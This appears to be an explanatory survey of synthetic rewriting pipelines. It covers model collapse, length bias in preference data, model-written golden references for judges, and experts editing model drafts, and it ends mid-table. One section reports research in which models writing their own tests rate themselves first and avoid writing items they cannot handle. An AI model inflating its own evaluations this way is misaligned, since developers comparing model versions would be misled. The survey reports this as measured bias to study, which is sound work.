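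Model collapse is the extreme case. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, found that when models train indiscriminately on model-generated content, rare kinds of content disappear. Each model produces slightly too much of what is typical, and the next model learns from that output. In a simplified version, every generation keeps a fraction λ of the previous generation's spread:

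spread after n generations = λⁿ × original spread

If λ is 0.9, only 35% of the spread is left after ten generations.

In *ForTIFAI*, Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) tested model collapse when the training data included some human text. At each of six stages, the latest model regenerated all the earlier training text, and the researchers added new human text. The human share fell from 100% to about 15%. A one-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, fell from 58.5% to 45.7%.

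Their remedy is a loss function that skips every token to which the model already gives a probability above 0.9, so training concentrates on less predictable text. With this loss, accuracy fell from 61.8% to 48.4%. Both figures are higher than with ordinary training, but the drop is slightly larger. The remedy looks better on a test of facts from text that the models had regenerated at every stage. On that test, accuracy fell below 75% between the first and second generations with ordinary training, and after three generations with the new loss. The abstract describes this as tolerating 2.3 times as much synthetic data, while the conclusion gives a factor of 1.7. Parker (2026), in *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs*, reports that a study of the method has appeared in the journal npj Artificial Intelligence.

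These losses in accuracy do not transfer directly to rewriting pipelines, because the experiments regenerate whole collections of text without checking them. A rewriting pipeline works from a fixed set of prompts, which keeps the subjects varied, and can use a judge or a test to discard bad rewrites. The model being trained has usually also already learned from a lot of human text. *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that errors grow exponentially over generations without enough real data, but that a model can prevent collapse by verifying its own output.

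However, a filter can also reduce variety, even if no answer gets worse. Suppose a developer keeps the better-graded half of a large set of answers whose grades are normally distributed. The spread of the grades shrinks by 40%, as intended. If the grade has a correlation of 0.5 with some feature of style, such as formality, the spread of that feature also shrinks, by about 8%. Five rounds of filtering and training would shrink it by about a third if each new model reproduced the style of its training data and the correlation stayed the same.

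### Telling substance from padding

Some of the added length improves the answer. In the bicycle example, the rewrite of candidate D is much longer than the original because it explains how to find and patch the hole. Many of the faults in RefineBench were probably omissions, which a model can repair only by adding text. A ban on longer rewrites would prevent these repairs.

Developers can test each added sentence by deleting it and checking whether the answer now lacks something the user needs. The advice to look for a thorn in the tyre passes because the cyclist may otherwise have another flat tomorrow, but the remark about Paris as a culinary capital can be cut. The result depends less on taste if the developer writes a checklist for the prompt before the rewriting begins.

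To test a judge, a developer needs pairs in which the shorter answer is better. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) describes a hard version, in which a correct answer with no reasoning is paired with a long, well-structured but wrong chain of reasoning from a strong model.

Questions with known answers can be used to test whether a trained model's longer answers are also more accurate. With CLAIR's rewrites, DPO lengthened answers by about 800 characters more than KTO-pair did. Averaged over all checkpoints, DPO changed the MixEval-Hard score by −1.68 points on the June version and +2.77 on the August version, against +0.79 and +2.92 for KTO-pair, so the extra text brought no gain in accuracy. But the method that added the least text was not the most accurate either, since APO-zero, which added 520 characters,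 had the best averages on both versions. The comparison is rough because the lengths come from a different set of prompts. It also doesn't measure whether the longer answers explain things better, which human readers would have to judge.

### Limiting the drift

The easiest precaution is to ask the reviser for minimal changes, but the essay experiment suggests that this is not enough. A program can also enforce a limit by rejecting rewrites that change too much. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues did this for length, mainly to catch cases in which the reviser had misinterpreted its prompt. Answers still became longer after training, so a limit meant to prevent drift would have to be stricter. The researchers also suggest designing the reviser not to add length.

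Matching the two answers in each pair has the most direct evidence, because the count hardly changed when both had three bold sections, but that evidence comes from one feature and one small model. Strict matching also discards rewrites that needed to be longer. A developer can instead balance the whole dataset so that the chosen answer is longer in about half of the pairs. By Curci and colleagues' formula, knowing which answer is longer then predicts the label no better than chance. The average lengths should match as well, because a few very long chosen answers could still teach the model to write more.

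Developers can also change the training loss. Suppose the goal is to maximise the reward minus a penalty of α for every token. The DPO derivation then gives:

loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l + α(n_w − n_l))

Here n_w and n_l are the numbers of tokens in the chosen and rejected answers. The added term is a constant for each pair. When the chosen answer is longer, the term lowers the loss and leaves the model with less to learn from that pair. If α is 0.001 and the chosen answer is 500 tokens longer, the pair's weight at the start of training drops from 0.5 to 0.38. If the chosen answer is 500 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.62. Training therefore relies more on pairs in which the shorter answer was chosen. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues point to two published methods that control length during training and note that APO could include such a control, but they did not test it.

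The length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. *CryptoAnalystBench* (2026) describes the correction as a simple regression. It works only if the model writes both short and long answers. If every answer is longer than the baseline's, there is no data on how the model would do at the baseline's length. Training a model to imitate answers that GPT-4-turbo wrote from scratch made its answers 1,883 characters longer, and D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suspect that this problem inflated its 6.99-point gain. They suggest also prompting such models for shorter answers.

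None of these controls restores variety across a dataset. The usual remedy in research on collapse is human text, but a model can avoid collapse and still write everything in the same tone. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) summarises some work that prevented collapse by keeping all the original data alongside the synthetic data, and other work that did so by keeping the synthetic share small. According to King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026), researchers believe that a single data point from the outside world could be enough to prevent collapse.

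To keep the style varied, developers probably need text that people wrote without a model's draft. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) compared such writing with model drafts that people had edited to match their own style. The edited drafts were more varied than the raw drafts but less varied than the unassisted texts.

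## Model-written answers as golden references

When a rewriting loop ends, developers can keep the final answer as a golden reference. Unlike a preference pair, a golden reference has no second answer to cancel its errors. How much harm those errors do depends on how developers use the reference.

### Three uses of a reference

In SFT, a model learns to imitate the reference. In grading, a judge can compare the reference directly with the answer under evaluation. A model can also turn the reference into a checklist of short yes-or-no questions, as happened for most of RefineBench, and a judge then grades answers by those questions.

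Suppose the golden reference for the leap-year question still gives 1682 as the year of Pope Gregory's decree. Training a model to imitate it makes the model more likely to give that year. One example probably won't change the model's answer if 1582 appeared many times in its earlier training data, but if the date rarely appeared, the model may well learn the wrong one.

When the same sentence is used as a reference for grading, it can reverse a verdict. The judge marks down an answer with 1582 because it conflicts with the reference, and passes an answer with 1682. If the developer builds preference pairs from these verdicts, the correct answer becomes the rejected one, and DPO trains the model away from the right date. If all the candidates give the same year, the error does no harm because it can't change their order.

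In a checklist, the sentence might become the question "Does the answer date the decree to 1682?" A correct answer then misses that item. On a ten-item checklist, it loses a tenth of its score if the judge counts items, but it fails outright if it has to meet every item, as in RefineBench. A human reviewer has a better chance of catching the error in a checklist, because the item states the claim on its own. The error disappears if the model that drafts the checklist leaves the date out.

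Omissions cause different problems. The golden reference for the bicycle question doesn't mention valves, so a model trained to imitate it doesn't learn from it to mention them, and a checklist based on it gives no credit for doing so. A judge that compares answers with the reference may treat advice about the valve as irrelevant and prefer a less complete answer.

One reference can also influence many training examples. Mehri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sample-Level Feedback*, started from 1,000 carefully chosen pairs of questions and answers. A model commented on what was good about each pair and what could be better. For each pair, it then used the comments on the question to write up to 20 new questions, and the comments on the answer to refine its replies to them. A small Llama model trained on 10,000 of the resulting examples won 35.9% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark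 of demanding user requests. The win rate was 30.8% when the model commented on each new reply separately. The method needs far fewer critiques, but a bad comment on one reference can affect up to 20 new answers. The prompt tells the model to ignore comments that don't apply, which should stop irrelevant comments more often than false ones.

### Judging without the right answer

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested the use of reference answers for grading responses to questions with definite answers. Nine analysts at a financial services company wrote 80 two-part conversations, or 160 questions, with full reference answers. Each question and answer took about an hour to write and check. In one question, a business leases telephones for two years with uneven payments, and the correct answer is that $7,875 of the cost belongs in the first year's accounts.

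The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. GPT-4 had written the original references, 15 of which were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). GPT-4 wrote 3 where the calculation needed −3, got an area of 0, and concluded that the three points lie on a line. The correct area is 3, so a judge relying on this reference would have marked every correct answer wrong.

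Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people graded each of the 1,200 answers as correct, incorrect or unsure. The researchers dropped the 14% of answers on which the graders reached no clear verdict. Five of the models then judged the rest with no reference, with a reference they had written themselves, or with one written by a person. Cohen's κ measures how well their verdicts agreed with the human ones:

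κ = 1 − (1 − p_o) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of verdicts on which the judge and the people agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Full agreement gives a κ of 1, and chance agreement gives 0. If they would agree on 50% of verdicts by chance and actually agree on 85%, κ is 0.7.

The table shows κ for three judges asked to pick the correct answer from two. The figures come from the paper's April 2026 revision.

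| Judge | Can the judge answer the question itself? | No reference | Own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Yes | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | No | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

Without a human reference, the judges agreed well with people only on questions they could answer themselves. On those questions, using their own references improved agreement a little, perhaps because the judges worked out the solution before reading anyone else's. On questions they couldn't answer, their own references didn't help and may have reduced agreement.

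A good reference can make up for a weak judge. When the judges graded one answer at a time, the small Qwen model with human references reached a κ of 0.63, while GPT-4o with its own references reached 0.52. GPT-4o was slightly better when both had human references (0.68). Qwen's lead disappeared when the judges chose between two answers. On F1, which penalizes both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers, Qwen with human references got 0.85 and GPT-4o with its own got 0.86.

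The human references had an advantage in this experiment. The graders saw the same references and were told to treat them as correct, so a judge that followed a wrong reference would still agree with the graders. The experts did make mistakes. For example, one published reference uses an appraised value of $550,744,248.99 where the question gives $550,750,000, though the difference is too small to change the rounded result.

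### What makes a reference good or bad

Krumdick and colleagues also tested whether it matters that a person wrote the reference. For the questions that GPT-4o could answer, they gave all five judges several kinds of reference.

| Reference | κ |
|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and confirmed as correct by people | 0.61 |
| Taken from an unrelated question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
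| Written by a person, then altered to be wrong | 0.21 |

The margins of error of the top two overlap, so a model-written reference that people have checked may be about as good as a human one. This is encouraging for rewriting pipelines, because checking an answer usually takes less time than writing one. A reference with a plausible error did far more harm than an irrelevant one. With the altered references, most of the judges' mistakes were rejections of correct answers, as in the leap-year example.

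Strong judge models sometimes disregard an incorrect reference. One altered reference had swapped the definitions of an annuity and an individual retirement account. GPT-4o identified the error and accepted the correct answer, even though Krumdick and colleagues had told it in the prompt that the reference was always right. They saw GPT-4o do this several times and saw no other judge do it.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how often unchecked references have to be right to be worth using. If a share q of them is correct, the average κ is about

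0.61q + 0.21(1 − q)

This is higher than the 0.46 for no reference only if q is above roughly 63%. The estimate is crude, because κ values do not average exactly and the errors the researchers introduced always changed the final result, while natural errors may not. Of the 40 original MT-Bench references, 62.5% were sound, so by this estimate they were about as useful as no reference. The developer of a rewriting pipeline could check a sample of 100 golden references by hand and compare the share of correct ones with this threshold.

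### References from a stronger model

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, got better results from unchecked references. They used 1,385 pairs of answers for which people had chosen the better one. The tasks included following instructions, summarising, rewriting and chatting. GPT-4o wrote one reference per prompt, and 11 open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters judged the pairs.

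The researchers suspected that judges make poor use of a reference when the prompt includes it without explaining how to use it. In their RefEval prompt, they instruct the judge to check each answer's facts against the reference and consider how closely the answer matches it. In a second version, RefMatch, they only ask which answer is more similar to the reference. The table compares both prompts with an older one from LLMBar, a benchmark for judges.

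| Prompt | Who wrote the reference | Average accuracy of the 11 judges (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | No reference | 72.3 |
| LLMBar | The judge itself | 73.3 |
| LLMBar | GPT-4o | 74.0 |
| Shi and colleagues | No reference | 73.7 |
| RefMatch | GPT-4o | 77.7 |
| RefEval | GPT-4o | 79.1 |

With the LLMBar prompt, GPT-4o's references were 0.7 points better than the judges' own, which is within the margin of error. Explicit instructions on how to use them added 5.1 points. Even with instructions, though, a reference helps little if it contains nothing the judge could not have produced itself. GPT-4o was right 87.6% of the time when it judged with RefEval and its own references, and 86.8% of the time with no reference.

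RefEval also discourages content that goes beyond the reference. This should reduce the reward for padding, but it would count against an answer that correctly added "check the valve" to the bicycle advice, so the rule is fair only if the reference is complete.

Weak judges gained the most. Llama-3-8B improved from 72.3% to 77.5%, while Llama-3.1-70B went from 85.6% to 85.9% and Qwen-2.5-14B got slightly worse. The strength of the model writing the references made little difference for Qwen-2.5-7B. On four of the five datasets, its accuracy rose from 71.0% to 73.5% with references from GPT-4o and to 73.1% with references from the older Tülu 2 7B. The difference was larger for the much stronger Llama-3.1-70B, which rose from 83.2% to 85.6% on the same datasets with GPT-4o's references but only to 83.4% with Tülu's.

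In another test, one of the researchers corrected 23 of GPT-4o's references without seeing the answers under evaluation. GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge on the 319 pairs of a deliberately misleading dataset rose from 86.8% to 88.4%. But the researchers had picked the 23 from cases GPT-4o had judged wrongly, so its accuracy on those pairs could only go up. The gains of about two points for three other judges are better evidence, since the cases weren't chosen by those judges' mistakes.

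### Training with references as target and yardstick

Shi and colleagues then used the same references in two ways to train a model. DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, answered 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts for about $40 in total. The training had four steps:

1. The student learned to imitate DeepSeek-V3's answers with SFT.
2. The student wrote five new answers to each prompt.
3. The student compared all ten possible pairs of its answers, with DeepSeek-V3's answer as the yardstick.
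4. The best and worst of the five became a preference pair for DPO.

The table gives the scores for two students, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a Qwen2.5-7B model. AlpacaEval is the length-corrected version.

| Training | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| Imitation only | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
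| Imitation, then DPO with the student judging without references | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Imitation, then DPO with the student judging with references | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| Imitation, then DPO with a trained reward model | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

Llama's AlpacaEval score rose by 28.9 points through imitating the reference answers and by another 13.6 through judging its own answers. Showing it the references while it judged added 5.6 more and made self-judging about as effective as a separate reward model. The references therefore helped more as answers to imitate than as an aid to judging. Matching words was a poor substitute for having Llama read the references. When a program scored the answers by how many words and word pairs they shared with the reference, the final AlpacaEval score was only 56.4.

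GPT-4o mini is a weaker writer, and its answers were much worse targets by the same benchmark. Llama scored 28.7 on AlpacaEval after imitating them, 42.6 after self-judging, and 44.4 after self-judging with the references. On Arena-Hard, adding the references raised the score much more, from 41.7 to 58.3, which is almost the same as with DeepSeek-V3's references. Shi and colleagues do not explain why the same references helped by 1.8 points on one benchmark and 16.6 on the other, and that gap is a reason to be cautious about both figures.

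Models also judged the answers on both benchmarks, GPT-4 for AlpacaEval and GPT-4o for Arena-Hard. DeepSeek-V3 scores 84.8 on AlpacaEval, so a student could raise its score by copying the parts of DeepSeek-V3's style that GPT-4 rates highly, without getting more facts right. The gain from references was substantial in coding and mathematics, where they are most useful for checking an answer, but a model judged those answers too.

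### Who knows more, the writer or the judge

The two papers mostly tested different combinations of writer and judge, which may explain why they seem to disagree about unchecked references. A reference helps when it contains something the judge would otherwise lack. GPT-4o's answer can give a 7-billion-parameter judge a missing fact or a better reading of the instructions. When GPT-4o writes a reference for itself, the reference can only contain information the model already has. Both papers found small benefits at best from these self-written references, and Krumdick and colleagues found possible harm on questions GPT-4o got wrong.

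The kind of task explains much of the remaining difference. A finance question has one correct result, so a reference with the wrong result leads the judge to the wrong verdict. Many of Shi and colleagues' prompts have no single correct answer, and one candidate was often better because it did what the user asked. If a user wants leap years explained in two sentences, a two-sentence reference that gives the wrong year, 1682, still helps a judge reject a full-page answer, but it won't help the judge choose between two short answers with different dates.

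Accuracy also means different things in the two papers. The 79.1% for RefEval is the share of pairs in which a judge agreed with people's preferences. People can prefer an answer without noticing a false date in it, so this figure doesn't measure how often the judges detected false statements.

Golden references work well in a rewriting pipeline when a strong reviser writes them for a weaker model's judge. The judge can then recognise good answers that it could not have written, but it will also follow the reviser's errors, probably more than GPT-4o did. The benefit shrinks as the weaker model catches up with the reviser.

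A shared reference also makes a panel of judges less independent. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, the average agreement between two judges rose from 76.6% to 81.4% when they saw the same references. The references may have raised agreement by making the judges more accurate, but a reference with a false date would also raise it by giving every judge the same wrong answer.

### Rewriting an answer into its own reference

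A fixed reference can also be unfair to good answers that differ from it. If the golden reference explains how to patch a bicycle tube, a judge may mark down an equally good answer about fitting a new one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *RevisEval*, tried to avoid this by producing a new reference for every answer:

r* = R(y | x, a), then score = F(y | x, a, r*)

The reviser R first rewrites the answer y to the prompt x, guided by the grading criterion a. The judge F then grades the original y, using the rewrite r* as the reference. This puts the pipeline's rewriting step to a different use. If R has to change a lot, y was presumably poor, but if R changes little, either y was good or R missed its faults.

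To compare two answers, RevisEval picks one at random, and the reviser rewrites it using the other as a guide. The next table shows the percentage of judges' decisions that matched human preferences. A "fresh" reference is a model's direct reply to the prompt, generated without access to the two answers. The Llama judge was trained on GPT-4's evaluations.

| Judge | Reference | MT-Bench | AlpacaFarm | LLMBar |
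|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | None | 81.2 | 70.9 | 72.6 |
| GPT-4 | Fresh, by GPT-4 | 81.5 | 67.7 | 79.9 |
| GPT-4 | Rewritten by GPT-4 | 83.0 | 72.9 | 79.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | None | 67.4 | 61.1 | 51.1 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Fresh, by Llama | 74.9 | 61.5 | 58.9 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Rewritten by Llama | 75.2 | 64.7 | 57.8 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Fresh, by GPT-4 | 78.0 | 65.5 | 63.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Rewritten by GPT-4 | 79.3 | 67.1 | 64.9 |

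The Llama judge's results depended more on which model wrote the reference than on whether the reference was fresh or rewritten. GPT-4's references beat Llama's own by an average of 3.7 points when fresh and 4.5 when rewritten, while rewriting added 0.8 points when Llama was the writer and 1.6 when GPT-4 was. (Elsewhere the paper gives lower results for Llama's own rewrites, 71.3% on MT-Bench and 54.9% on LLMBar, which would eliminate the 0.8-point gain.) For the GPT-4 judge, rewrites helped most on AlpacaFarm, where a fresh reference had made it less accurate. On LLMBar, whose prompts often allow only one correct response, the fresh reference was slightly better than the rewritten one.

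RevisEval makes two model calls for each verdict, but the extra call doesn't explain the improvement. GPT-4 was less accurate when it judged three times without a reference and took the majority verdict.

Even human-written references can make a model's scores agree less with human ratings when many different answers are acceptable. For endings to short stories, Zhang and colleagues measured how closely GPT-4's scores followed the order of human ratings, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. The result was 0.24 without a reference, 0.18 with a human-written ending and 0.25 with a rewritten one. In translation, where good answers resemble each other more, human references worked about as well as rewrites.

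The rewrite may keep the original's errors. If the reviser has wrongly learned that the Gregorian reform happened in 1682, it will improve the wording of the leap-year answer but leave the date unchanged. The judge then finds the same year in both texts and treats the match as evidence that the year is correct. A fresh reference from the same model would probably contain the error too, but not always, because the model would generate the date without the wrong one in its context. A reference from another model would be more likely to contradict the wrong date.

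In one published example, GPT-4's rewrite kept much of the original. The story begins with a two-year-old cousin eating an apple, and the ending under evaluation has him bring apples from his class, drop them and "throw them back up". GPT-4 made this fluent but kept the class and the dropped apples, and had the boy toss the apples around. That was good enough for grading fluency, and GPT-4's score moved from 1 to 3, closer to the human rating of 3.8. The rewrite would be a poor reference for judging whether the plot made sense.

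In another example, a user asks which word group "Happy" and "Joyful" belong to. One answer is "Happy -> Emotions" and the other, which people preferred, is "Emotions". GPT-4's fresh reference described the words as synonyms, and the judge chose the first answer. The rewritten reference was just "Emotions", and the judge correctly chose the second, but the reference was identical to that answer. A reviser that left the worse answer unchanged could just as easily lead the judge to choose it.

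Zhang and colleagues checked the quality of the rewrites on LLMBar, where a model rated their correctness 4.75 out of 5 on average, compared with about 3.2 for the original answers. This suggests that the reviser fixed many faults, though a model grader can miss the same errors as a model reviser. For factual questions, a developer could use the rewrite to grade clarity and completeness, and check the facts against a source that the reviser didn't write.

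### Tests that a model writes for itself

Developers can also collect prompts and golden references into a test set, but a model that writes the whole test may score higher on it than it should. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) studied this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Each model wrote 200 texts in each of four languages with little online text, including Bemba and Aymara. All three models translated the texts into English, and the model that had written them graded the translations.

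The researchers ranked the three systems on every text and compared each model's view of itself with the view of the other two:

self-bias = the model's average rank on its own test − its average rank on the other models' tests

A lower rank is better, so a negative self-bias means a model favours itself. Claude had an average rank of 1.12 on its own test, 1.56 on Gemini's and 1.78 on GPT-4.1's, which gives a self-bias of −0.55. GPT-4.1's was −0.29 and Gemini's −0.26. Each model came first on its own test.

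Part of this bias came from the grading. When an independent translation metric graded the same kind of test, the biases shrank to −0.09 for Claude, −0.24 for GPT-4.1 and −0.12 for Gemini. The rest came from the texts. In these languages, each model wrote repetitive text with its own distinctive patterns, which it translated better than the other models did. About 22% of Gemini's texts kept repeating the same phrases. Choosing the most varied texts from a larger set reduced the bias.

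A model can also make a test easier for itself by writing the reference at the same time as the question. When Gemini wrote Bemba texts together with their English translations, the models' translations of these texts had far fewer errors than when it wrote the Bemba alone (2.7 against 8.5 on a scale where lower is better). Xu and colleagues conclude that a model avoids writing texts it can't translate. The effect was much smaller for GPT-4.1 and Claude. In a rewriting pipeline, the equivalent would be a model that writes both the prompts and the golden references, and so rarely writes a prompt it can't answer correctly.

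The bias is weaker in languages the models know well. On chat prompts in English and Korean, Gemini and Claude hardly favoured themselves, although GPT-4.1's bias stayed at about −0.2. The three models also largely agreed when they ranked weaker open models. Self-written tests are therefore most misleading when developers compare models of similar ability, as they must to decide whether a new version is better than the last. This measure used no human grading, so it shows how much the models disagree about themselves but not which of them is right.

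### One reference or several

If a question has several good answers, a developer can give the judge more than one reference. For the bicycle question, one could explain how to patch the tube and another how to replace it. *MORQA* (Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) tested this on medical questions that patients had asked with photographs. Medical professionals wrote several reference answers to each question, and doctors rated the models' answers. The table shows how strongly two judges' scores correlated with the doctors' ratings, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

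| Subject | Judge | No reference | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wound care | GPT-4o | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Wound care | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Skin conditions | GPT-4o | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Skin conditions | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.41 |

Every additional reference helped in wound care, but for skin conditions the first one more than doubled the correlation and further ones made no consistent difference. Yim and colleagues suggest that the references for skin conditions varied too much. Two dermatologists may name different conditions from the same photograph, and a judge that sees both diagnoses may accept either. Each subject has only about 100 questions, so small differences between the columns could be due to chance.

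Even with three expert references, the judge still preferred model-written text. In the wound-care data, GPT-4o gave its own English answers an average of 0.61 out of 1 and expert answers 0.55, while human experts gave them 0.86 and 0.98. The comparison isn't quite even, because the judge had three references when scoring GPT-4o's answers but only two when scoring an expert's, since the answer being scored was excluded. The reversal was larger in Chinese, where GPT-4o gave its own answers 0.78 and expert answers 0.66, while human experts gave them 0.66 and 0.98.

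Using several model-written references also helps, but less. Shi and colleagues collected references from five leading models, had each judge decide once with each reference, and took a majority vote. Average accuracy was 81.4% with one reference, 82.2% with three and 82.3% with five. On four of the datasets, accuracy was 78.2% with a single reference and 78.9% with separate decisions followed by a vote, but only 76.2% when one prompt contained three references and asked for overall similarity to them.

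Those references came from different models. If a single reviser had learned the wrong year, five references from it would probably all give 1682. If references from different model families give different years, a program can flag the question, and a person has to look up only one date.

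## Human experts as editors and authors of references

Experts may write a golden reference from scratch, edit a model's draft, or only read the draft and approve it.

Suppose a historian supplies the reference for the leap-year question. If she writes it from scratch, she has to recall or look up the year of Pope Gregory's decree, so the wrong year, 1682, appears only if she makes that mistake herself. If she edits a draft that contains the error, she has to notice it in a fluent paragraph. If she only has to approve the draft, she may let a small fault pass to avoid sending the answer back. But a draft can also remind her of a point she would have left out, such as the rule about century years.

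### What doctors change in a draft

In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine eye surgeons in India answer 144 patients' questions about cataract surgery. Each question got one answer that a surgeon wrote from scratch, one GPT-4o draft that a surgeon edited by hand, and one that a surgeon changed by giving the model instructions. Surgeons who had not worked on that question rated the answers without knowing how each was produced.

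| Method | Average length (characters) | Average time (seconds) | Drafts changed | Harmful ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing from scratch | 90 | 52 | – | 14 |
| Editing by hand | 335 | 28 | 24% | 7 |
| Editing by instruction | 352 | 46 | 35% | 5 |

Both editing methods got better ratings for accuracy, completeness and safety than writing from scratch. But the surgeons left 110 of the 144 drafts in the hand-editing condition unchanged, so this largely compares GPT-4o's text with very short human answers. Nobody rated the original drafts, so we can't tell how much the editing added.

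Some corrections clearly mattered. One draft assured patients that no needle goes into the eye, which a surgeon corrected because some steps do use needles. Another told patients to fast for six hours, when two are enough under the usual local anaesthetic. But one surgeon, who tells his own patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, left in advice to wait one week because the draft was "not completely wrong". Such advice could easily remain in a golden reference that an expert has approved.

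Giving the surgeons drafts saved time only when they left them unchanged. When they edited a draft, they took about 50 seconds, as long as writing an answer from scratch. Paying experts per answer therefore gives them a reason to approve drafts unchanged.

### Anchoring on a suggestion

People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, an effect called anchoring. Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, had four policy experts label paragraphs from interviews about AI policy in India, using a list of 20 topics. Each expert labelled one interview with GPT-4's suggestions and another without them. On average, the experts chose 71.4% of GPT-4's labels when they saw its suggestions and 44.0% when they didn't. They also worked more than twice as fast with suggestions, at 225 words per minute instead of 96.

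The experts may have accepted many suggestions because the suggestions were right, but the study had no independent set of correct labels to check them against. Results from an earlier stage, when the experts drew up the topic list, suggest that a draft also narrows what people look for. Two experts with GPT-4's list agreed on 12 topics, while two without it agreed on 27. The pairs may have had different interviews, which could explain some of the gap. But GPT-4's list had no equivalent for five of the topics that all four experts put in the final list, including civil society advocacy and policing.

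Omissions are hard to catch in a golden reference for the same reason. A bicycle mechanic who edits the answer about patching a tube will probably correct a wrong step, but nothing in the text will prompt her to mention the valve if the answer leaves it out.

### OpenAI's HealthBench comparison

In May 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and compared doctors' answers with edited and unedited model answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create 5,000 conversations and about 48,000 grading criteria. Each criterion is worth positive or negative points, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains. GPT-4.1 checks which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the points earned divided by the highest possible total.

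In an invented example, a parent asks about a baby's fever. An answer earns 5 points for advising urgent care and 3 for asking the baby's age, and loses 4 for recommending aspirin. An answer that advises urgent care and recommends aspirin, but doesn't ask the baby's age, scores (5 − 4)/8 = 0.125.

OpenAI had some doctors write answers alone and gave others model answers to work from. Doctors who started from answers by September 2024 models improved them, while doctors working alone scored lowest. With April 2025 models, editing no longer improved the answers, and on their own, o3 and GPT-4.1 outscored the doctors. The Decoder reports scores of 0.32 for GPT-4o from August 2024 and 0.60 for o3 but none for the doctors, so its account doesn't show how large the gaps between doctors and models were.

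### Why editing stopped helping

The obvious explanation is that the models had improved. An editor can add up to 0.68 to an answer that scores 0.32, but only 0.40 to one that scores 0.60, and the points missing from the higher-scoring answer are probably harder to find. However, these scores come from the same criteria and grader whose fairness is in question.

*Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* cites a randomised trial in which access to a language model did not improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model alone outperformed them by 16%. The doctors can't simply have copied the model, or they would have scored about as well as it did.

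Another possibility is that the grading favours answers written in a model's style, but GPT-4.1 seems to apply the criteria much as doctors do. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1's decisions with 6,200 grades from doctors and got a macro-F1 of 0.707, almost the same as the 0.709 OpenAI reported. (Macro-F1 averages the accuracy measure F1 over "met" and "not met" decisions, and 1 is perfect.) The Decoder reports that doctors agree with each other about as well. A small preference for GPT-4.1's own style might still not show up in that average.

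The criteria may matter more than the grader. *Does the Citation Matter?* used 41,180 criteria to grade Google's AI Overviews, and 70% described content that an answer should include, which gives long answers more chances to earn points. The cataract surgeons' unaided answers averaged 90 characters and would probably have missed most such criteria, even where the advice was sound. OpenAI itself points out that doctors don't normally write chat-style answers.

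This could explain why doctors working alone scored so low, but it doesn't easily explain the change between the two dates, because doctors improved the September 2024 drafts, which were also in a model's style. Length could have contributed if the newer drafts were fuller, because editors often cut, and a cut can lose points even when it makes an answer clearer for a patient. When the cataract surgeons edited drafts by hand, the average length fell from 356 characters to 264.

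The doctors may also have deferred to the newer drafts. If editors leave three quarters of the drafts alone, as the surgeons did, the edited set will score much like the originals no matter how much the editors know. Deference alone doesn't explain why editing helped in 2024, but better drafts may make editors less watchful. To separate the effects, researchers could plant the same errors in old and new drafts and count how many the doctors correct. They could also have other doctors, who haven't seen the criteria, compare each draft with its edited version.

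*Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* (Kokita, Haruna and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that doctors can still improve a recent model's drafts. Intensive-care specialists in Japan answered 15 questions from dying patients or their families, either alone or by revising GPT-5's drafts. Thirty doctors and nurses rated the answers from 1 to 5.

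| Answer | Medical validity | Empathy |
|---|---|---|
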